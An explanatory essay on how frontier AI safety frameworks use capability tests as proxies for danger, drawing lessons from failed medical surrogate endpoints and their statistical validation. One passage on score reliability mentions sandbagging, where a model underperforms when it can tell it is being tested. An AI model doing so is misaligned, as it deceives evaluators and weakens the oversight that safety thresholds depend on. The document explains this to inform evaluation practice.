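# When a passed AI capability test should trigger a safety response, and what medicine's surrogate endpoints teach

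## Surrogate endpoints, capability tests and safety thresholds

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome they care about, because they can get it sooner or more cheaply. The outcome itself, such as death or a stroke, is called the true endpoint. Companies that build advanced AI models make a similar substitution. They can't wait for serious harm to learn whether a model could help someone cause it, so they test the model and treat its scores as signs of danger. Many of these companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when those signs appear. The usefulness of such a promise depends a good deal on how well the test stands in for the danger. Doctors and statisticians have debated the same question about surrogate endpoints in medicine for decades.

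### Blood pressure and stroke

High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, and a patient whose reading drops from 160 to 150 feels no different. People take a daily pill to lower their blood pressure because high pressure damages blood vessels and makes a stroke more likely. In a trial of a new blood-pressure drug, stroke is therefore a true endpoint and the blood-pressure reading is a surrogate.

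Researchers measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes mainly because strokes are rare and take a long time to occur. Suppose that 5 in every 100 untreated patients will have a stroke within five years, and that a new drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. Researchers would need to follow about 4,200 patients in each arm of the trial for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose the same drug also lowers systolic pressure (the upper figure in a reading) by 5 points on average, among patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 15. Researchers would need about 140 patients per arm to have the same chance of detecting that effect, and they could have a result within weeks.

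The smaller trial measured blood pressure, so the researchers can draw conclusions about strokes only with the extra assumption that lowering pressure with this drug protects people as it did with earlier drugs. That assumption is fairly safe, since large trials of many different drugs support it, and regulators approve new blood-pressure drugs based on the readings. But it could still be wrong for any new drug. A pill could lower pressure and damage the heart in some other way, and a trial of a few hundred patients over a few weeks would probably not reveal the damage.

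### How a safety framework works

AI developers call the most capable current models frontier models. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer states which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The dangers these frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

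METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. People in the field call this kind of conditional promise an if-then commitment.

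Lawmakers have since built on these voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The steps are easiest to follow in a single company's document, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach, and has since promised, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise it. The framework starts from something like a true endpoint, severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of ability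 that might lead to such harm, OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability described in words. A "High" ability would significantly increase an existing risk, and a "Critical" one would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that the help has to go beyond what the novices could have got from the tools of 2021. The nearest equivalent threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This wording is from version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed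 as current in December.

Neither definition includes a test or a score. It is unclear how much help is "meaningful", or whether raising a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in two hundred would count as significant. Two careful people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Putting numbers into the definition doesn't remove the need for judgment. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to progress at double their earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No test of a model can measure that gain directly.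 Somebody has to estimate the pace of progress and then judge how much of it AI caused.

So developers turn to proxy tests, which are benchmarks, exercises or studies used in place of observing the dangerous ability directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, sorts the common approaches by how they connect to harm. A relative assessment takes the fewest resources. The developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for a particular skill that experts believe would-be attackers need but lack, such as competence in laboratory work. A threat simulation most closely resembles a real attack. Novices attempt a safe imitation of an attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference between the two groups'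 results is the model's uplift.

The more realistic methods cost more, just as a stroke trial costs more than a blood-pressure trial. The Forum says developers use the cheap comparison for models well behind the frontier and move to the expensive methods when it cannot settle the matter, though in practice they often run several at once. OpenAI similarly starts with a set of automated tests for every model within the framework's scope. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, then check the automated results.

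A score needs a cut-off before it can trigger anything. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. Its framework does not include the figures, and a score above the cut-off is not decisive, because the final determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". METR found that two companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. At the other end, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

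Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases it. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. For its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises automated filters on users' requests and the model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users, and security measures against theft of the model. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

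### From a score to a harm

Suppose a model correctly answers nine in ten questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and its developer wants to use that score to judge the chance of a biological attack. The developer has to assume that a model with this score could guide a novice through the laboratory work, and that this ability makes attacks more likely. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

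A test score can overstate or understate a model's capability. It may be too high, for instance, if the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the model has learned the textbook answers but couldn't help a beginner with practical lab work. It may be too low because models often refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal looks like ignorance unless the testers use a version that answers. Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, such as by writing better prompts or providing software tools that let it work through a problem in steps. A model may also underperform when it can tell it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, but still regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the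 model.

Even if testers measure a capability perfectly, the link from that capability to harm rests on a threat model, an account of who would do the damage and what currently stops them. An AI model that supplies laboratory skill is dangerous if lack of skill is the obstacle, but it may change little if the obstacle is getting hold of materials or if very few people want to attempt such harm. The threat model can also understate the danger, since an AI model might open a route to harm that the experts never thought of and so never tested. OpenAI will track a category of ability closely only if it can identify a plausible causal pathway to severe harm that people could not already bring about with existing tools. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires an argument about the future, and there is no record of past AI-assisted catastrophes to check that argument against, in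 the way that a cardiologist can check blood pressure against strokes.

The direction of good news also differs. When a blood-pressure drug does well on its surrogate, the company is pleased and the drug moves closer to the market. On a test of dangerous capability, a pass means that the model succeeded at the dangerous task. It is the worrying result, and it brings delay, expense and restrictions on the product. A drug company therefore has a commercial reason to hope the surrogate moves, whereas an AI developer with a launch date has a reason to hope for a poor score. (Tests of safeguards work the ordinary way round. There a company wants to see the filter catch the attack.)

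### Reached, ruled out, or neither

A developer can reach one of three verdicts about a capability threshold from test results. It may conclude that the model has reached the threshold. It may rule the threshold out, which means showing with stated confidence that the model falls below it. Or it may be unable to rule the threshold out, because the evidence is too weak to support either conclusion.

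Developers can easily mistake a lack of evidence that a model can do something for evidence that it cannot. A model that fails tasks much easier than a real attack is probably well short of the threshold. Once it solves all of those tasks, they provide little information about how close it is to the threshold, and the developer needs harder ones. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

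OpenAI's framework has no separate entry for unclear cases. Its internal safety group may find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The company reported an unclear case anyway in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability in its coming model Astra. About three weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

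### Who runs the tests and who decides

Developers mostly test their own models and then rule on the results themselves. At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. The staffing of this work is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

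Anthropic's arrangement is similar. In-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway.

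Outsiders have a growing but limited part in this. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see a fuller version of the report than the public does, and they may publish their disagreements.

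METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide what to do next.

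## How trusted medical surrogates misled doctors

A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still leave patients worse off. Doctors learned this from three large trials that ended early between 1989 and 2008. They had good reasons to trust the surrogate each time, and in two cases they were already treating patients based on it. In all three, more patients died in the treated group than in the comparison group.

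### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Afterwards the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body, may contract before it has filled, which produces an extra beat. Cardiologists worried about these beats even in patients who hardly noticed them, because people who had many of them after a heart attack were more likely to die. The beats could plausibly cause these deaths, since an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricle quivers and stops pumping. Several drugs suppressed the beats, and *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) noted that doctors often prescribed them for that purpose.

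According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked one of the drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with existing heart disease. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

The trial gave the drugs a good chance to succeed. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they received either a drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The drug group therefore included only patients whose surrogate the treatment could improve.

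In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months. Doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but the drugs increased them, with 43 such deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

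Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure or non-fatal heart attacks than patients on placebo. The placebo patients also had an unusually low death rate for heart attack survivors, 3.9% in the first year according to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991). Without them for comparison, the deaths on the drugs might have looked normal. A small trial wouldn't have helped much either. With 50 patients in each group, the same death rates would produce about four deaths on the drugs and two on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

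The researchers went on testing a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop early again. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

Flecainide now carries a prominent warning for patients who have had a heart attack, but doctors still use it for other rhythm disorders. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely, to patients with forms of heart disease the trial did not cover. There is also some dispute about what went wrong before the trial. The philosopher Bennett Holman, whose argument appears in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, sees the episode as a case of massive bias from drug-company sponsorship. If Holman is right, better reasoning about surrogates would have solved only part of the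 problem.

### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. By the early 2000s, large trials had also shown that statins, which lower LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, reduce deaths. So a drug that greatly raised HDL looked like the natural next step.

Pfizer's torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Drugs of this type could raise HDL by 50% to 100%, far more than niacin, the next most effective drug. One physician told MDedge after the trial that "we had a lot of really high hopes for torcetrapib."

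Pfizer's main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took the statin atorvastatin, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib was a clear success on both surrogates, as HDL in the group taking it had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%.

The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. By then 82 patients taking torcetrapib with a statin had died, against 51 taking the statin alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). That is roughly one extra death for every 240 people who took the drug. In the full analysis, the estimated increase in the risk of death was 58% (95% confidence interval, 14% to 119%). Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks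 and strokes, rose by 25%.

One possible cause of the harm was blood pressure, which torcetrapib had raised by about 5 points. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This doesn't fully rule out blood pressure, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and patients with larger falls in potassium, a likely result of extra aldosterone, had a higher risk of death. The investigators never established a cause and could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

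Other evidence raised doubts about HDL itself. In *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) used ultrasound inside the arteries of 1,188 patients to see whether the drug slowed the build-up of fatty deposits. Despite the large rise in HDL, imaging studies found no such benefit. Eli Lilly later tested another CETP blocker, evacetrapib, which also improved patients' cholesterol readings. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues reported in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that after a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients taking evacetrapib had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Evacetrapib did not increase cardiovascular events as torcetrapib had, but the improved cholesterol readings brought patients no visible protection.

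### Blood glucose and the ACCORD trial

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. In studies that followed patients over time, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. Guidelines recommended near-normal levels for some patients before any large trial had tested whether reaching them prevented heart attacks.

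Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm*, recalled that doctors widely expected intensive treatment to bring a modest benefit or, at worst, none. Hoogwerf, an investigator in the ACCORD trial, also described earlier reasons for doubt. In a trial from the 1970s, patients taking the glucose-lowering drug tolbutamide had about twice the rate of cardiovascular events and deaths as patients on placebo. It had also never been clear whether glucose caused heart disease or was only associated with it, since people with high glucose also tend to have high blood pressure, excess weight and unhealthy blood fats.

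The ACCORD trial tested a blood-sugar target rather than a particular drug. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, report that 77 centres in the United States and Canada recruited 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. In the intensive group of 5,128 patients, doctors aimed to bring HbA1c below 6%, using whatever combination of drugs was needed. In the standard group of 5,123, they aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year the typical patient was at 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

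After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group had died. That is one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The trial's monitoring committee recommended ending the intensive regimen, and the sponsor stopped it 17 months early.

The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks than the standard group (186 versus 235) but more deaths from cardiovascular causes. Researchers who counted only non-fatal heart attacks would have judged the treatment a success.

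Gerstein and colleagues looked for an explanation but found none. Patients in the intensive group needed medical help for dangerously low blood sugar about three times as often, but in each group the reviewers judged only one death to be probably related to low blood sugar. More of the intensive group had taken rosiglitazone, which regulators had approved because it lowered glucose and which later left the European market over concerns about heart risks. The analysis found no sign that the drug accounted for the deaths.

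The evidence that the treatment killed people is weaker here than in the other two trials. If the treatment had no effect on deaths, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Hoogwerf cites two other large trials of intensive treatment, ADVANCE and the Veterans Affairs trial, and neither found a significant increase in deaths. But *Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* points out that none of the three trials significantly reduced cardiovascular events. The safer conclusion is that lowering glucose this far did not bring the protection earlier studies had led doctors to expect.

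HbA1c is still useful. A British trial published in 1998 found that strict glucose control reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. HbA1c can therefore be a good guide to blindness even though it is a poor guide to death.

### Why the surrogate and the outcome come apart

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described several ways a surrogate can fail. Fleming later went through them in a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

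Sometimes the surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome. Fleming's example is HIV in pregnancy. Mothers with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Raising a mother's CD4 count with the drug interleukin-2 does not make transmission less likely, because the count is not part of how the virus spreads. The count still helps doctors identify mothers at high risk.

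A disease can also cause harm through several pathways, only one of which involves the surrogate. A treatment that acts only on that pathway will look more effective on the surrogate than it is. The surrogate can also fail to show a real benefit when the treatment works through a different pathway. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder considered judging it by how well the children's cells killed bacteria, but decided to count serious infections as well. The drug cut infections by 70% and had no measurable effect on the killing of bacteria, so the researchers would have rejected an effective treatment if they had relied on the surrogate alone.

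Finally, a treatment may have effects that bypass the surrogate, like a pill that lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in some other way. Fleming places CAST in this group, and the results fit. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, yet more patients died of abnormal rhythms, so the drugs probably caused fatal rhythms of their own. But the trial could not show whether suppressing the beats did any good, because counting deaths measures only the sum of a drug's effects. Perhaps suppression prevented a few deaths while the drugs caused many more, or perhaps the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart and removing them had no benefit.

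Torcetrapib probably had two problems. Its effects on blood pressure and aldosterone were unrelated to cholesterol and could have harmed patients whatever happened to HDL. The evacetrapib result also suggests that raising HDL in this way does little to prevent heart attacks, which would put HDL off the causal path to them, at least for these drugs. Fleming draws a further lesson about "bridging," his term for applying a surrogate that worked for one kind of treatment to another. Changes in blood fats had predicted the benefits of statins well, but they failed to predict the effects of torcetrapib, which worked by a different mechanism.

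ACCORD is the hardest trial to classify. The fall in non-fatal heart attacks suggests that glucose is one cause of heart disease, but lowering HbA1c does not remove the risks from blood pressure, weight and blood fats. If the treatment caused the extra deaths, it must have done so through something HbA1c does not measure. Gerstein and colleagues list the speed of the reduction, low blood sugar and interactions between high doses of several drugs among the possible causes. Fleming also uses ACCORD to illustrate that a bigger improvement in a surrogate is not always better.

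### The surrogate paradox

A drug can raise the death rate even though it improves a reading and patients with better readings live longer. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 similar patients take a new drug. A blood test gives each patient a good or a bad reading. On placebo, 500 patients have a good reading, and 5% of them die, compared with 15% of those with a bad reading. The drug increases the number of good readings to 800. If the death rates for each reading stayed the same as on placebo, total deaths would fall from 100 to 70. But the drug is also toxic in a way the blood test does not detect, which adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

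| Group | Reading | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Good | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Placebo | Bad | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Drug | Good | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Drug | Bad | 200 | 40 | 20% |

In total, 120 people die on the drug and 100 on placebo. The drug prevents 30 deaths by improving readings but causes 50 through toxicity. Yet in both groups, patients with good readings survive more often than patients with bad ones, so a doctor who checked would find that the test still predicted survival among people taking the drug.

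The correlation can persist even if the reading has no effect on survival. Suppose now that the drug is harmless and a good reading is only a sign of a healthy heart. The drug gives 300 more people a good reading without changing their hearts, so each of them still has a 15% risk of death. In both groups, 100 people die. In the group taking the drug, about 9% of people with good readings die (70 of 800), compared with 15% of those with bad readings. Good readings still predict a lower risk of death, although improving them has saved nobody.

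Fleming described a similar case in the same talk. People with advanced kidney disease often have too few red blood cells, and doctors treat them with a drug that makes the body produce more. In one trial, researchers compared the standard dose with a higher one intended to bring patients' levels up to normal. In both groups, patients whose red-cell level was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised the level by almost 10 points on average, but the death rate was 30% higher than on the standard dose. Judging by the correlation, deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter. Fleming attributes the extra deaths to effects of the drug that did not depend on the red-cell level, probably including blood clots.

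The doctors in all of these cases made a similar mistake. They knew that patients with better readings tended to live longer, and they took this as evidence that improving a patient's reading would prolong that patient's life. But the patients with better readings were often healthier in other ways. Someone whose HbA1c is 6.4% without much treatment probably has milder diabetes than someone who needs several drugs to reach the same figure. The drugs don't make the second patient as healthy as the first, and they may add risks of their own.

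*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 paper on cancer trials, notes that proposed surrogates usually predict the true endpoint well when researchers compare patients, but less often when they compare the effects of treatments. According to *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, says that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient". Researchers also need evidence that treatments which improve the surrogate tend to improve the true endpoint, which usually takes many trials to gather.

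## What it takes to show that a surrogate works

Statisticians first tried to set a standard for surrogates that researchers could check without data from dozens of trials. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed that a measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true endpoint. This means a drug must change the surrogate if and only if it changes the true endpoint.

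Checking that definition directly requires many trials, so statisticians use four conditions instead. In these conditions, Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint.

1. Treatment affects the surrogate.
2. Treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Here f(T | S) means the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value. The fourth condition, the important one, requires that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the outcome.

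The toxic drug in the last section's example fails this condition, and so does the harmless but useless drug. Among patients with good readings, 5% died on placebo, 10% on the toxic drug, and about 9% on the useless one.

### Why Prentice's condition is so hard to meet

Even a small treatment effect that bypasses the surrogate will normally break the fourth condition. Prentice worked through an example from breast cancer screening, where colleagues wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. For the condition to hold, women without an advanced cancer must have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad. But women with an advanced cancer must also face the same risk whether or not they were screened, which requires a narrow definition. It isn't obvious that any definition could meet both requirements.

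Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the comparison group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier exposure.

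Testing the condition is also difficult. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, adjust for the surrogate, and check whether any effect remains. The surrogate has failed if a statistically significant effect remains, but if none does, the trial may simply have been too small to detect it. Almost any surrogate would pass in a trial of 50 patients. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) conclude in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the criteria can expose a poor surrogate but can never truly validate a good one.

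The second condition causes a more practical problem, because researchers who already have convincing evidence that a treatment prolongs life no longer need a surrogate for it. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, ran into difficulty with this condition when they tested whether the time until cancer progressed could stand in for survival in trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The two were very closely related, but in the two largest trials the effect of treatment on survival fell just short of significance (P = 0.079), so strictly speaking the surrogate failed the condition.

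Even a surrogate that meets all four conditions can mislead someone who looks only at averages. Suppose that 30% of patients with a low reading die, compared with 10% of those with a normal reading and 8% of those with a high one, whatever treatment they receive. On placebo, everyone has a normal reading, so 10% die. A new drug moves 80% of patients to high and 20% to low. The average reading improves, but 12.4% of patients die, because the risk of death rises by 20 percentage points for patients who move to low and falls by only 2 points for those who move to high.

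### The proportion of the effect explained

A natural response is to drop the requirement that the surrogate capture all of the treatment's effect and to measure how much of it the surrogate captures. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed this formula:

Proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ effect before adjusting)

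If the effect disappears after adjustment, the proportion is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, it is 0.

They tried it on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of men on the drug and 8.8% on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, the drug's effect was −0.261. After they adjusted for each man's cholesterol at one year, it was −0.131. The proportion explained was therefore 1 − (0.131 ÷ 0.261), or about 50%.

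The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 7% to 591%, too wide to be informative. The formula divides one uncertain number by another, and when the treatment effect is only just distinguishable from zero, the ratio can take almost any value. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a treatment effect needs to be at least four times its standard error before researchers have a good chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains even half of it. The effect of cholestyramine was just over twice its standard error, even though the trial enrolled thousands of men and lasted more than seven years.

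The estimated proportion also depends on the scale. In one of their examples, the same data give 50% on the log-odds scale and 73% on another reasonable scale. Errors in measuring the surrogate distort the estimate too. Cholesterol varies from day to day, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of the effect due to cholesterol, and even a perfect surrogate would look imperfect.

The "proportion" can be above 100% or below zero, so it isn't a true proportion. In the ovarian cancer trials it was 134%, because the estimated effect of treatment on survival changed direction after adjustment. The toxic drug from the last section gives a negative value. It raised the death rate by 2 percentage points overall, but by 5 points among patients with the same reading. The formula gives 1 − (5 ÷ 2), so the surrogate explains minus 150% of the effect. The value is negative because the drug's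 benefit through the surrogate partly offsets its toxicity, but it's hard to see what a regulator should do with such a number.

### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs suggested in 1998 separating two questions that the proportion explained combines. The first is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients on the same treatment. The second is how large a treatment's effect on the outcome is compared with its effect on the surrogate.

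In the ovarian cancer trials, the correlation between time to progression and survival was 0.94 after accounting for treatment. The treatment's effect on survival was 0.65 times its effect on time to progression, with both times on a logarithmic scale. Using that ratio to predict a new treatment's effect on survival requires assuming that the ratio is the same for every treatment, and one pair of effects is not enough to check that.

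To get more data points, Buyse and colleagues set out a two-stage method in their 2000 paper. It treats each trial as one observation of how a treatment's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on the true outcome.

In the first stage, researchers estimate both effects in every trial. For patient j in trial i:

S_ij = a_i + α_i × Z_ij + error
T_ij = b_i + β_i × Z_ij + error

Z_ij is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the others. So α_i is the effect of treatment on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is its effect on the true endpoint. The error terms are the differences between patients that neither the trial nor the treatment accounts for. If patients who do better than expected on the surrogate also do better than expected on the true endpoint, the two errors are correlated, and this correlation is the patient-level association.

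In the second stage, researchers plot one point for each trial, with the effect on the surrogate along the bottom and the effect on the outcome up the side, and fit a line:

β_i = c + d × α_i + error

The quality of the fit is the trial-level association, which statisticians usually report as R²:

R² = 1 − (variance of the β_i around the line ÷ total variance of the β_i)

An R² of 1 means every trial lies on the line, so the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, while an R² of 0 means the line doesn't help predict it at all. The slope doesn't have to be 1. If halving a reading always cut deaths by a tenth, the reading would be an excellent surrogate. The surrogate doesn't have to cause the outcome either, but one that predicts the outcome without causing it is more likely to fail with a new type of drug.

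Buyse and colleagues argue that differences between the trials are an advantage. If the relationship holds across different kinds of patients and treatments, there is more reason to expect it to hold in the next trial.

The method needs a lot of data. Four ovarian cancer trials were too few, so Buyse and colleagues split the two larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 points, some based on as few as two patients. In a small trial or centre, if the treated group happens to contain healthier patients, it will do better on both the surrogate and the outcome, and the treatment will appear to have improved both. Enough small trials could produce a sloping line for a treatment that does nothing. Statisticians can adjust for this, but Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) note in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* that the adjusted models often fail to produce an answer.

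### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Patient-level and trial-level association can be very different. When patients with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no remaining invasive cancer, which is called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, which compared this response with how long patients lived without the cancer returning or progressing. Patients who had a complete response had a 56% lower rate of such events. But across the trials R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so researchers could predict almost nothing about a treatment's effect on these events from how much it increased the number of complete responses.

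Part of the explanation, as in the last section, is that patients with less dangerous tumours are more likely to respond and more likely to stay well. Another reason, which the paper describes as probably the most important in general, is that doctors can see the surrogate and act on it. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who did not respond, those patients may catch up, and the drug with fewer early responses may end up with the same survival as the other drug. This could happen even if the surrogate were on the causal path to the outcome.

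Defenders of the surrogate point out that the analysis included only 12 trials, mixed different types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. These are good reasons to doubt that 0.03 is the right figure for every type, but they don't justify relying on the patient-level association instead.

Disease-free survival, the time a patient lives after surgery without the cancer returning, did much better. In eight trials with 21,480 patients who had HER2-positive breast cancer, R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. Unlike most blood tests and scans, disease-free survival is partly correlated with overall survival by definition, because a death counts as an event in both.

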